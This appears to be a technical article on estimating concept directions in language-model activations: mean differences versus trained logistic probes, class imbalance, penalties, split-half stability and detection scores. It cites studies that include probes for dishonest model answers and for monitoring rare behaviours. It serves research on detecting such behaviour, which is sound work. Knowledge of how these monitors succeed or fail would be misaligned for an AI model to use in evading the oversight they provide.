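The true mean difference, Δ = μ₁ − μ₀, does not depend on the class prior π, because each mean is taken over its own class. If class 0 consists of false statements, adding more of them makes the estimate of μ₀ more precise and leaves the estimate of μ₁ unchanged.

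The class sizes do affect the sampling error. The average of n independent activations lies at an expected squared distance of tr(Σ)/n from the true mean, where tr(Σ), the trace of the covariance matrix, is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The errors in the two centroids are independent, so they add up:

expected squared error of Δ = tr(Σ₁)/n₁ + tr(Σ₀)/n₀

If the classes have the same covariance, the error is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀.

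| True / false statements | 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ | Error relative to 500/500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 0.0040 | 1 |
| 50 / 950 | 0.0211 | 5.3 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.0400 | 10 |

With 1,000 statements, a split of 50 true and 950 false has about 5.3 times the error of an even split. Discarding 900 false statements to balance the classes nearly doubles that error. Adding more false statements could reduce it by at most about 5%, because almost all of it comes from having only 50 true statements. Any large improvement therefore requires more true statements.

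Class imbalance does not bias the direction found by the plain difference of means, although *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly 5,000 examples per class for its mean-difference probes to avoid such a bias. An even split is still the best way to divide a fixed labelling budget when the classes are equally spread out. If one class has four times the total variance of the other, the best split gives it twice as many examples.

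### Thresholds, accuracy and AUROC

A threshold at the overall mean, μ₀ + πΔ, shifts with the class prior π, while one halfway between the projected centroids does not. With 5% true statements, the overall mean is only a twentieth of the way from the false centroid to the true one.

Suppose 5% of statements are true, and the scores in each class are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for false statements and 2 for true ones. These are the score distributions along the mean difference in the earlier two-coordinate example, and they give an AUROC of 0.92.

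| Threshold | True statements found | False statements called true | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (overall mean) | 97% | 46% | 56% | 76% |
| 1.00 (midpoint) | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 2.47 (highest accuracy) | 32% | 0.7% | 96% | 66% |
| None (call everything false) | 0% | 0% | 95% | 50% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within the two classes. The same direction can have poor or excellent plain accuracy, depending on the threshold. The most accurate threshold labels two-thirds of the true statements false and is only one percentage point more accurate than calling every statement false. A logistic regression fitted to these scores would use this threshold, because the probability of "true" reaches one half there.

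*PRISM* (2026) trains probes on language models that call external tools. For one of these models, always predicting the more common class is 99.92% accurate. Each model produced 2,560 validation responses, so about two of this model's responses belonged to the rare class if all of them had usable labels. *PRISM* selects layers by balanced accuracy, which removes the advantage of always guessing the common class but not the sampling error from having so few rare examples. With two rare examples, classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points.

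AUROC estimates the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so its expected value doesn't depend on the class prior either. For the same reason, it doesn't measure how many alarms would be false in use. In the example, 78% of the statements above the midpoint threshold are false, even though the AUROC is 0.92. Researchers monitoring for a rare behaviour therefore often report the share of positives found at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. In the example, that share is about 37%.

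### When imbalance turns a trained probe

A logistic probe trained without a penalty keeps its direction under class imbalance if the true log-odds are linear in the activation and there is plenty of data. By Bayes' rule, the fraction of true statements, π, adds the same constant, log(π/(1 − π)), to every activation's log-odds. Going from equal classes to 5% true statements lowers them all by log 19, or about 2.94, which changes the bias b but not the weights w.

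When the log-odds aren't linear in the activations, logistic regression finds the linear score with the lowest average loss. That average depends on the proportion of examples in each class, so changing the class balance can rotate the probe's direction even with unlimited data.

Class imbalance can change the Fisher direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, when the two classes have different covariances. Suppose the mean difference Δ is (2, 0) and each coordinate has variance 1 within each class, but the coordinates have correlation 0.8 among false statements and 0 among true ones. If a fraction π of the statements are true, the pooled within-class covariance, Σ = (1 − π)Σ₀ + πΣ₁, has correlation 0.8(1 − π), so the Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.8(1 − π)).

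| Share of true statements | Fisher direction | Angle from the mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | (1, −0.76) | 37° | 0.925 |
| 50% | (1, −0.40) | 22° | 0.939 |
| 95% | (1, −0.04) | 2° | 0.925 |

The mean difference is (2, 0) in every row, with an AUROC of 0.921. The Fisher direction turns by 35 degrees between the first and last rows but ends with the same AUROC. A detection score would therefore not show that the class ratio had changed the direction.

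For Gaussian classes, AUROC depends on the sum of the score's two within-class variances, whatever the class sizes. The best direction for AUROC therefore comes from averaging the two covariance matrices with equal weight. This average is noisier when one class is small, because a covariance matrix estimated from 50 examples then counts as much as one estimated from 950. If the true covariances are the same, weighting by class size gives a less noisy estimate.

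Logistic regression also pools the covariances, but with different weights. For Gaussian classes, setting the gradient of its expected loss to zero and applying Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian averages, gives

w ∝ (πB₁Σ₁ + (1 − π)B₀Σ₀)⁻¹Δ

Here B₁ and B₀ are the averages of p(1 − p) over true and false statements, respectively, where p is the probability that the probe assigns to "true". Since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, a class's influence on the direction depends on both its size and how many of its examples lie near the decision boundary.

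### Owen's limit

*Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Owen, 2007) analyzes logistic regression when the number of rare examples, n, stays fixed and the number of common examples, N, goes to infinity. The intercept falls without limit, like −log N, because the rare class becomes less probable, but the weights can still converge to a useful direction.

The reason is visible in the equations for the fit. At the optimum, the sum of (1 − p)x over the rare examples equals the sum of px over the common ones, and the same holds with x replaced by 1. When N is huge, every p is close to zero. The factor 1 − p is then nearly 1, and p is nearly exp(w · x + b). Dividing one equation by the other cancels b and leaves

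mean of the rare examples = average of x over the common class, weighted by exp(w · x)

Logistic regression thus finds the w that reweights the common class until its mean coincides with the rare mean. If the common class is Gaussian with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, this reweighting shifts its mean by Σ₀w, so

w → Σ₀⁻¹(x̄ − μ₀)

where x̄ is the average of the rare examples. The formula looks like the Fisher direction, but only the common class supplies the covariance. Owen doesn't assume that the classes have equal covariances, or that the rare class is Gaussian. In the example with unequal correlations, the probe's direction approaches (1, −0.8), 39 degrees from the mean difference, as true statements become rare. If false statements become rare instead, it approaches the mean difference itself.

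In the limit of extreme imbalance, a trained probe depends on the rare examples only through their average, so it uses no more information about the rare class than the mean difference does. Owen checked this on a drug-discovery data set of 29,812 compounds, of which 608 were active, with six measurements per compound. Replacing all 608 active compounds with one artificial compound at their average barely changed the weights, and the scores before and after had a correlation of 0.9999. If the rare examples are lies of two quite different kinds, the probe is fitted to the average of the two, which may resemble neither. Owen suggests fitting a separate regression for each cluster of rare examples.

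The result requires that the common class not have very heavy tails. If the common class follows a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a Gaussian, the weight shrinks to zero. The common class must also surround the rare class's mean, meaning that a fixed share of common examples lies beyond that mean in every direction. When Owen spread the common class evenly between 0 and 1 and put the rare mean at 1.25, no reweighting of the common examples could bring their mean to 1.25, and the weight kept growing.

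Language model activations often fail the second condition. Fewer than 4,096 examples can't surround any point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because they all lie in a flat subset of it. The condition can also fail when a concept is well separated, because the rare mean then lies far outside the common examples. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) report gaps of more than 20 within-class standard deviations along the Fisher direction on every data set they used. The gaps may be inflated, because the paper computes them on the same half of the data used to fit the probes. Owen's formula therefore suits a subtle concept with hundreds of thousands of common examples better than a typical probing data set, where the penalty largely determines the direction.

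### Penalties, class weights and resampling

A penalty makes the direction depend on the class prior even when the logistic model is correct. Start with a probe that predicts π for every statement, and put a penalty of (λ/2)(w · w) on the average loss. One step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, gives

w = (Σ_T + λ/(π(1 − π)) I)⁻¹Δ

where Σ_T is the total covariance. This is a member of the ridge family, with an effective penalty of 4λ for equal classes and about 21λ when 5% of statements are true. The same software setting therefore pushes an imbalanced probe closer to the mean difference. With λ = 0.1 and a correlation of 0.8 in both classes, the one-step direction lies 30 degrees from the mean difference at 50% and 14 degrees at 5%. A full fit would give somewhat different angles, but researchers who compare probes across class ratios should choose the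 penalty afresh for each ratio.

A more direct remedy is to use class weights, which usually multiply the loss of each example in class k by n/(2nₖ) so that each class contributes half of the total weight. With plentiful data, this gives the same fit as equal classes would, which removes any rotation due to the class prior and returns the effective penalty to 4λ. It doesn't add information about the rare class, whose 50 examples now carry as much weight as the other 950. The weighted probe's probabilities are also based on half of all statements being true. Subtracting 2.94 from the log-odds corrects them for a prior of 5%. Class weights don't change the mean difference.

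Class weights also lose their effect on a logistic probe when the training classes are separable and the penalty is close to zero. The loss of an example at distance m from the decision boundary is then about exp(−tm), where t is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying this loss by 19 is equivalent to moving the example closer to the boundary by log(19)/t. This distance is 0.15 at t = 20 and shrinks to zero as t grows, so the probe tends to the same maximum-margin direction with or without class weights.

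Resampling can also balance the classes. Including each rare example 19 times is equivalent to giving it a weight of 19. Splitting off the test data before copying keeps copies of the same statement from appearing in both the training and test sets. Deleting common examples can also balance the classes, but it discards information. The loss is small when common examples are extremely plentiful. With 50 rare examples, cutting the common examples from 95,000 to 950 raises the expected squared error of the mean difference by only about 5%.

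### Tests on language models

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether extra negative examples help. They trained probes to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. With 1 to 10 positive examples, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. The test sets always had equal numbers of positives and negatives.

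With few positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC for the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. This roughly fits the error formula. With ten positives, using 1,750 negatives instead of ten about halves the squared error of the mean difference. The proportional reduction is similar with 100 positives, but there is less error to remove. The gains didn't carry over well to spam text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 with few positives but the share of spam found at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 0.031.

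Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling. They left testing the mean difference and LDA to future work. Their closest method to the mean difference scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the positive centroid minus its cosine similarity to the negative one. This is equivalent to scaling both centroids to length 1 before subtracting them, and the scaling makes the result sensitive to imbalance. Noise lengthens a centroid estimated from a few examples, so scaling shrinks its true component more than it shrinks that of a well-estimated centroid.

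In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues varied the class ratio much more systematically. They used 113 data sets and 19 ratios from 5% to 95% positive, with the same ratio in training and test data, and scored probes by AUROC. They tested whether probes work better on the output of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, and found no meaningful average improvement at any ratio. The ordinary methods in the comparison included logistic regression but no mean-difference probe. The reported scores are also those of whichever method did best on validation data, so they don't show how logistic regression itself responds to imbalance.

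Neither study compares the direction of the mean difference with that of a trained probe as the class ratio changes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues use balanced accuracy to compare the plain mean difference, the version corrected by Σ⁻¹ and logistic regression, but only at the class ratio in their data. There appears to be no direct test on language models, so the claim that imbalance rotates trained probes more than mean differences is supported only by mathematics.

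Such a test would need a measure of similarity that doesn't change with the class ratio. Ordinary cosine similarity meets this requirement, but the Mahalanobis cosine similarity that Ying and colleagues recommend does not, because it weights the dot product of two directions by the total covariance, which contains the term π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. In the original two-coordinate example, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity between the mean difference and the Fisher direction is 0.82 with equal classes and 0.68 with 5% true statements, although both directions stay fixed. In simulations, Ying and colleagues found that this similarity predicted AUROC less consistently when the class prior varied between 50% and 0.4%. A linear fit explained 84% of the variance, down from 98% on their main data.

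### Many classes of unequal size

With more than two classes, class proportions can affect a subspace built from centroids. Each column of the label covariance is a centred centroid, μₖ − μ, multiplied by the class's share of the examples, πₖ. A class with 30% of the examples therefore gets a column 100 times as long as a class with 0.3% whose centroid is equally far from the overall mean. This rescaling doesn't change the full span of the columns, which is consistent with the near-equal scores that Naowarat and colleagues found for the centroid and label-covariance subspaces of 28 professions with unequal numbers of examples.

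Class imbalance can affect which directions remain when a researcher keeps only the leading components. Suppose classes A and B each have 49% of the examples and C has 2%, with centroids at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 3). In PCA on the three unweighted centroids, the leading component is the second coordinate, because C lies far from the other two. With the label covariance, it is the first coordinate, because that separates the two common classes. If the researcher keeps one component, the unweighted method loses the difference between A and B, and the label covariance loses the coordinate that sets C apart.

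Unweighted centroids can be a poor choice when some classes are rare, because the centroids of those classes are noisy. In 4,096 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, a centroid estimated from ten examples lies about 20 units from its true position. If the true centroids are only a few units apart, the leading component may consist mostly of this noise.

Researchers also make a direction for each class by subtracting a global mean from its centroid. If the global mean is the average of all examples, then

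μₖ − μ = (1 − πₖ)(μₖ − μ_rest)

where μ_rest is the average of all examples outside class k. The direction contrasts the class with everything else, and "everything else" consists mainly of the most common other classes. Averaging the centroids equally gives every other class the same say. With the same three centroids but shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, the direction for B is (1.82, −0.06) with the average over examples and (1, −1) with the average over centroids, a difference of 43 degrees. The first contrasts B almost entirely with A, while the second contrasts B with the midpoint between A and C. A paper that reports a class direction should therefore state which mean it subtracted.

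Centring also affects the cosine similarity between class directions. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that if K centroids have equal length after their unweighted mean is subtracted, their average cosine similarity is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the data. An earlier version of the work treated an average of about −0.10 among ten categories as evidence of learned structure, but random groupings scored as well or better. Negative similarity between class directions is partly a result of the subtraction, so it isn't good evidence that a model represents the classes as opposites.

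### Imbalance inside the classes

Equal class sizes don't guarantee that the classes contain the same kinds of text. Suppose half of the statements are true, but 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones are about sport. Let g be the shift in the activation when a statement is about sport, and v the shift when it is true. Then

Δ = v + (0.8 − 0.2)g = v + 0.6g

If g is perpendicular to v and has the same length, the mean difference lies 31 degrees from v. If g is still perpendicular but three times as long as v, the angle is 61 degrees. Class weights won't help, because the classes are already equal in size.

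The remedy is to subtract the means within each topic and then average the differences. Among sport statements, the mean of the true statements minus the mean of the false ones is v, because g appears in both means and cancels. The difference is also v among the other statements. If truth has a different effect in each topic, the average depends on the weight given to each topic, which the researcher has to choose. Matched pairs of statements are the extreme case, where each pair is its own topic.

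Stratifying makes the estimate somewhat less precise. With 500 true and 500 false statements, each topic has 400 statements of one kind and 100 of the other. Averaging the two topics' differences equally gives about 1.6 times the squared error of the unstratified estimate, which is usually worth accepting to remove 0.6g. Stratifying also requires topic labels and both true and false statements in every topic, so it could not have worked on Goodfire's version of Waterbirds, where every training bird appears on the background that matches its class.

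A trained probe can also pick up the topic, because the topic helps to predict the label during training. How much the probe relies on the topic depends on the noise. Suppose v and g each have length 1 and lie along separate coordinates, with independent noise in each. The topic adds a variance of 0.16 along g within each class, so the Fisher direction weights the two coordinates by 1/s_v and 0.6/(s_g + 0.16), where s_v and s_g are the noise variances.

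| Noise along v | Noise along g | Mean difference, angle from v | Fisher direction, angle from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31° | 27° |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 31° | 13° |
| 1 | 0.1 | 31° | 67° |

If truth is easy to read from the activations, the probe relies little on topic, and its direction is closer to v than the mean difference is. If topic is much easier to read than truth, the probe mainly detects topic.

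Kantamneni and colleagues found that, in a data set of human and ChatGPT-3.5 text, the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Their probes used the activation at the last token. When they ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Adding synthetic examples to the rarer class can hurt a probe if there are too many of them. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o mini to write extra spam from one to ten real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but performance fell when synthetic spam increased the positives tenfold or twentyfold. They suspect that the probes began to fit the style of the generated text, which appeared only in the positive class.

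The remedy for the mean difference also works for a probe if the loss gives each combination of topic and label equal total weight. In the sport example, each statement in the groups of 400 gets a weight of 0.625, and each statement in the groups of 100 gets 2.5. Topic then no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so the probe gains nothing from treating sport as evidence that a statement is true. It may still put weight on the topic coordinate to cancel noise.

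## Whether repeated estimates give the same direction

If a model represents truth along a direction w, a researcher who repeats the estimate with new statements of the same kind should find nearly the same direction. If the new direction is very different, the first one mostly reflected the sample it came from. A probe can still detect true statements when its direction changes between samples, because many directions can separate true statements from false ones, but the direction must be stable to support the claim that the model represents truth along it.

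Researchers can check whether repeated estimates agree by splitting the labelled examples in two, estimating a direction from each half and computing the cosine similarity between the two directions. This similarity is called split-half agreement. For two k-dimensional subspaces with projection matrices P_A and P_B, a similar measure is tr(P_A P_B)/k, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones, where d is the dimension of the activation space.

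### How two accurate directions can disagree

Suppose a probe with 4,096 weights is trained on 60 examples. After centring, the 60 activations span at most 59 dimensions, which leaves at least 4,037 perpendicular to all of them. Adding a vector from those remaining dimensions to the weight vector w shifts every training score by the same amount, and the bias can cancel the shift, so all of these weight vectors fit the training data equally well. Training with a squared penalty gives the one that lies within the 59 dimensions, but another 60 examples would span a different 59.

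Accuracy can remain high even when repeated estimates give different directions. Suppose the within-class noise is independent with variance 1 in each of the 4,096 coordinates, and the class means are 6 units apart. With 76 examples per class, the squared error of the estimated mean difference is about 2 × 4,096/76, or 108, while the squared length of the true difference is 36. The estimate then has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true direction. Two estimates from separate samples have nearly perpendicular errors, so their cosine with each other is about 0.25. Each still classifies about 93% of new examples correctly, because the class means are about three standard deviations apart along each estimated direction.

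Trained probes have another source of instability because they correct for the covariance of the noise, which they must also estimate from the sample. The correction magnifies errors along directions with little variance. When the classes are perfectly separable and there is almost no penalty, the few examples nearest the boundary determine the weights. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a linear classifier with no training errors in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and data set, so perfect separability is common.

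### Agreement between halves in three languages

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* measures split-half agreement for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Native speakers of each language wrote 100 pairs of messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. The researchers took activations from three of Google's Gemma 4 models (E2B, E4B and 12B) and from Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama.

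For each model and language, they used ten topics to choose the layer where mean differences agreed best. They rejected layers where the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more with a direction for message length. They then repeatedly split the other fifteen topics into a group of seven (28 pairs) and a group of eight (32 pairs). They kept all pairs on a topic in the same group, because a topic that appeared in both would make the two groups' directions look more alike.

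The table gives some of the results at the last token. The accuracy column is for another probe at the same layer, trained on the ten selection topics and tested on the other fifteen.

| Model and language | Agreement, mean difference | Agreement, probe weights | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, English | 0.858 | 0.516 | 98% |
| 12B, English | 0.812 | 0.397 | 99% |
| E2B, Hausa | 0.708 | 0.298 | 77% |
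| AfroLlama, Yoruba | 0.365 | 0.133 | 74% |
| E2B, Yoruba | 0.105 | −0.016 | 63% |

The 12B model's English probe is a nearly perfect detector, but probes fitted to two halves of the data have a cosine similarity of only 0.40. Mean differences agreed better between halves than probe weights did in all 23 combinations of model, language and token method that had an eligible layer, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them.

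For E2B in Yoruba, neither method found a repeatable direction. The main estimate for the mean difference, from 100 splits, had a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.30, and the estimate varied from −0.12 to 0.28 depending on which topics were used to choose the layer. A probe still predicted sentiment better than chance, which supports the claim that sentiment is readable at that layer but does not establish its direction.

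The comparison favours the mean difference in one respect, because the researchers chose layers for stable mean differences and didn't repeat the test at layers chosen for stable probes. They also used the same penalty setting, C = 1, throughout. Three authors per language wrote separate blocks of topics, so some disagreement between halves may come from differences between writers.

Low agreement also makes directions from different data sets harder to compare. Under standard assumptions about independent errors, an agreement of r between halves implies an agreement of 2r/(1 + r) between two samples of the full size. This correction raises 0.858 to 0.92 and 0.105 to 0.19. If two data sets have the same underlying direction, the expected cosine between their estimates is the geometric mean of their corrected agreements.

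For E2B, the cosine between directions from native Yoruba and from human translations into Yoruba was 0.06, against an expected 0.08, so noise alone could explain why the two directions are nearly perpendicular. For AfroLlama, native and machine-translated Yoruba gave a cosine of 0.16 against an expected 0.57, so noise is a less convincing explanation. The expected value isn't a strict ceiling, since data sets that share topics can also share errors. A low cosine between a probe and a mean difference likewise needs to be compared with how closely repeated estimates from each method agree.

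### Whether a tuned penalty makes probes stable

Gao and colleagues argue that a well-tuned probe can be both accurate and reasonably stable. Their method, RAPTOR, standardises the activations and fits a logistic regression with a squared penalty. It tries 100 penalty strengths, from 10,000/n down to 0.01/n for n training examples, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. If several strengths tie, it keeps the strongest.

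Gao and colleagues compared RAPTOR with a probe that uses a fixed penalty of 1/n and with the plain mean difference. In the usual software convention, a penalty of 1/n is the same as C = 1. The multilingual results therefore apply to this kind of baseline probe and don't show how stable a tuned probe would have been.

Gao and colleagues measured stability by estimating the direction 20 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the training and validation data, and averaging the absolute cosine between the directions from every pair of runs. They tested three language models on six data sets, covering topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech. The table gives mean accuracy and median stability across the 18 combinations of model and data set, with both measures first averaged over layers.

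| Method | Accuracy | Cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, tuned penalty | 80.1% | 0.90 |
| Probe, fixed penalty | 76.5% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 73.4% | 0.99 |

Tuning improved accuracy and stability, the latter in 15 of the 18 combinations. The mean difference was the most stable in all 18 but the least accurate on average. Its lower accuracy may come partly from its threshold, which was halfway between the class means.

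A cosine of 0.90 is weaker evidence of a repeatable direction here than it would be between separate halves, because any two runs share about 80% of their examples. Errors in their averages therefore have a correlation of about 0.8. Even if labels were assigned at random once and kept for every run, the mean differences from two runs would have a cosine of about 0.8. If probe weights behaved like averages, 0.90 between these overlapping samples would correspond to about 0.38 between separate halves, and 0.99 to about 0.92. This conversion is rough because probe weights are not averages, but it shows why these figures can't be compared directly with the multilingual ones.

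Gao and colleagues also explain how the penalty works in a simplified model where the noise has equal variance in every direction. They split the fitted weights into a part of length a along the true direction and a perpendicular part of length s. Two probes trained on separate samples then have a cosine of about

a²/(a² + s²)

Accuracy in this model also depends only on a/s and rises with it, so the penalty that gives the most accurate probe also gives the most stable one. A trade-off between accuracy and stability can arise when the noise variances are unequal, because a strong penalty reduces the probe's dependence on a poorly estimated covariance but also weakens the correction that makes the probe accurate. The stability test compares only a tuned and a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show how large this trade-off is in real activations.

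### When one coordinate dominates the mean difference

The mean difference has a weakness too, because it doesn't adjust for coordinates with enormous variance. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) ran into this problem in *Don't Ask* while building directions for four states, such as sad versus happy, in eight language models. They had each model answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposing instructions and compared the average activations.

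They divided each coordinate of the mean difference by its average within-class variance, which is the Fisher formula with all covariances set to zero. To compare layers, they scored 40 texts that they had not used to find the direction and measured the gap between the class means in standard deviations. Without the scaling, the separation collapsed or reversed over whole ranges of layers. The scaling was necessary for the Gemma 3 models, which have much of their activation variance in a single coordinate, and for one of the four directions in Qwen 2.5 7B.

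An invented example with two coordinates shows how the separation can almost disappear. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1,000 and the same mean in both classes. The second has a standard deviation of 1, and its class means differ by 3. With 24 responses per class, sampling error in the first coordinate's mean difference is typically about 289, so the estimate is about (289, 3) or (−289, 3). Scores along either direction are almost entirely noise from the first coordinate. Dividing each coordinate by its variance changes the estimate to about (±0.0003, 3), and the classes are 3 standard deviations apart along that direction.

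The unscaled estimates can also look stable when they aren't. If one noisy coordinate dominates, two separate samples would give directions that are either nearly parallel or nearly opposite. The cosine would average about 0 over many such pairs, but its absolute value would be close to 1. The multilingual study keeps the sign of the cosine, but Gao and colleagues use absolute values, so a dominant noisy coordinate could inflate their stability figures, including the 0.99 for the mean difference.

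### What standardising changes

Let sⱼ be the standard deviation of coordinate xⱼ, and let zⱼ be the standardised value of xⱼ. Dividing the probe weights by sⱼ converts them back to the original coordinates, as before. A direction of movement must instead be multiplied by sⱼ, because shifting zⱼ by uⱼ shifts xⱼ by sⱼuⱼ.

The mean difference of standardised activations is Δⱼ/sⱼ. Converting it back to the original scale as a shift (multiplying by sⱼ) returns Δⱼ, but converting it as a set of weights (dividing by sⱼ) gives Δⱼ/sⱼ², which is close to the direction that Martorell and Bianchi use. Researchers who standardise first therefore need to report which conversion they used.

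Standardising affects a trained probe mainly through the penalty. In terms of the converted weights ωⱼ = wⱼ/sⱼ, the penalty λΣⱼwⱼ² becomes λΣⱼsⱼ²ωⱼ², which discourages large weights on high-variance coordinates. As the penalty becomes very strong, the direction of the converted probe approaches Δⱼ/sⱼ². It approaches the plain mean difference only if the probe is fitted to unstandardised activations.

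Skipping the conversion can change the cosine a great deal. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, the mean difference is (10, 1), and the probe's weights on the standardised coordinates are (1, 1). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.77, but the converted weights are (0.1, 1), and their cosine with the mean difference is 0.20. If both directions are expressed in standardised coordinates, they are identical. Any of these spaces works for a comparison, provided both directions are in the same one. Gao and colleagues convert their own probe's weights but leave the directions from one competing method, xRFM, in standardised coordinates, so xRFM's stability of 0.70 isn't directly comparable with the others.

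Conversion can also give most of the direction's length to a coordinate that hardly varies, because it divides that coordinate's weight by a tiny standard deviation. Probes from different samples may then have cosines close to 1 because of that coordinate alone. Researchers can check for this by recomputing the agreement without the few largest coordinates.

### Repeatable directions can still be wrong

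When the multilingual study averaged activations over all tokens in a message, the Yoruba sentiment directions at layer 2 of AfroLlama had a split-half agreement of 0.943 on the selection topics. But the sentiment direction at that layer also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the direction for message length. Without the length check, the researchers would have chosen this layer as the most reliable.

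An outlier coordinate could produce this result, although *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* doesn't test this explanation. Suppose the first token has a very large value in one coordinate, such as 500, and the other tokens have values near zero there. Shorter messages then have higher averages in that coordinate, about 25 for a 20-token message and 20 for a 25-token message. Even a small difference in length between pleased and annoyed messages could therefore dominate the mean difference.

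More data would push agreement between the halves towards 1 without removing the effect of length. Splitting by topic wouldn't reveal the error, because pleased and annoyed messages would differ in length in both halves.

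## How well each direction detects the concept on new data

Most comparisons of the mean difference with trained probes measure detection. Researchers fit both directions on part of a data set and test them on the rest, where the trained probe usually scores higher. Fewer researchers have tested them on data from a different source, where the ranking is less clear.

### New examples from the same data set

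*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) compared the mean difference with logistic regression and LDA on 17 concepts in six language models, or 102 combinations. Each concept had 250 pairs of short texts written by language models. One text in each pair expressed the concept, and the other was a close match without it. All three methods used the same layer and the same 400 training texts and 100 test texts. Henry kept both texts in a pair on the same side of the split, because a near-copy of a test text in the training set could inflate a fitted probe's test score.

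Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, LDA 0.997 and the mean difference 0.965. LDA beat the mean difference in 82 combinations, tied in 15 and lost in 5. Henry attributes the losses to rounding. Most of the wins were small. In the 54 combinations where the mean difference already reached 0.99, LDA scored 0.002 higher on average. In the 22 where the mean difference fell below 0.95, LDA scored 0.117 higher on average, and these 22 account for nearly four-fifths of the total gap. With 50 positive and 50 negative test texts, a single AUROC near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a single gain of 0.002 is well within sampling error, but chance is unlikely to explain an average gain of 0.117.

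Henry warns against giving much weight to the count of wins. The activations have 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions, so a probe with 400 training examples can fit any labels perfectly. Logistic regression scored exactly 1 on the test texts in 67% of combinations, compared with 17% for the mean difference, and many "wins" are small differences just below 1. The test scores are still valid because they come from texts the probe never saw. The perfect fit is mainly a problem for the weights, which can change a lot from one sample to the next.

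The mean difference did worst on deception, threat severity, causation and authorization. On the last three, logistic regression did at least as well as its average, so the activations contain information that the mean difference misses. Deception was hard for both methods (0.976 for logistic regression and 0.880 for the mean difference), and Henry suspects the labels are the cause. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the pairs for deception and for causation, because many of the negative texts expressed the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. The causation result may therefore reflect how well each method distinguishes causation from its opposite.

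The mean difference needs labels to form its two averages, just as a probe needs them for training. Henry nevertheless calls it "unsupervised" and presents it as the option for researchers without labels.

### Two centroids in a reduced space

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of factual correctness, seems to contradict Henry. It uses last-token activations from correct and incorrect answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. In Qwen2-7B, a rule that compares an answer's distances to the two class centroids reached an AUROC of 0.907 with 400 labels, against 0.894 for logistic regression. With 100 labels or fewer, the two methods' AUROCs were within about 0.005 of each other.

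However, neither method used the full activations. Cho and colleagues first reduced them to eight coordinates with partial least squares (PLS), which uses the labels. The first PLS coordinate is the projection onto the mean difference, the direction with the greatest covariance with the label. PLS then subtracts from the activations whatever that coordinate predicts, finds the direction of greatest covariance in the remainder, and repeats. The subtraction takes into account correlations between activation coordinates, which the mean difference ignores.

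The earlier two-coordinate example shows the effect. The mean difference is (2, 0), the within-class correlation is 0.8 and the classes are the same size. The first PLS coordinate is x₁. It predicts 0.4x₁ of the second coordinate, which leaves x₂ − 0.4x₁, and the class means of that remainder differ by −0.8. In the new coordinates the centroids therefore differ by (2, −0.8). Comparing squared distances to them gives the score

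2x₁ − 0.8(x₂ − 0.4x₁) = 2.32x₁ − 0.8x₂

which has the direction (1, −0.34). Its AUROC is 0.97, compared with 0.92 for the mean difference and 0.99 for the Fisher direction. A two-centroid rule after PLS is therefore partly a corrected probe.

Cho and colleagues also tested the mean difference in the full space, after standardising each coordinate. It scored below their linear probe on all nine models, by between 0.009 and 0.074, with the largest gap in Qwen2-7B (0.842 against 0.916). They don't say whether the linear probe used the full or the reduced activations, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The full-space scores match those of one-component PLS to three decimals on every model, as they should if the first component is the mean difference. Without standardisation, GPT-2's score dropped from 0.719 to 0.469, while the other four models tested this way lost less than 0.02. Cho and colleagues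 attribute the drop to coordinates with very large values, a problem Martorell and Bianchi also found in Gemma 3.

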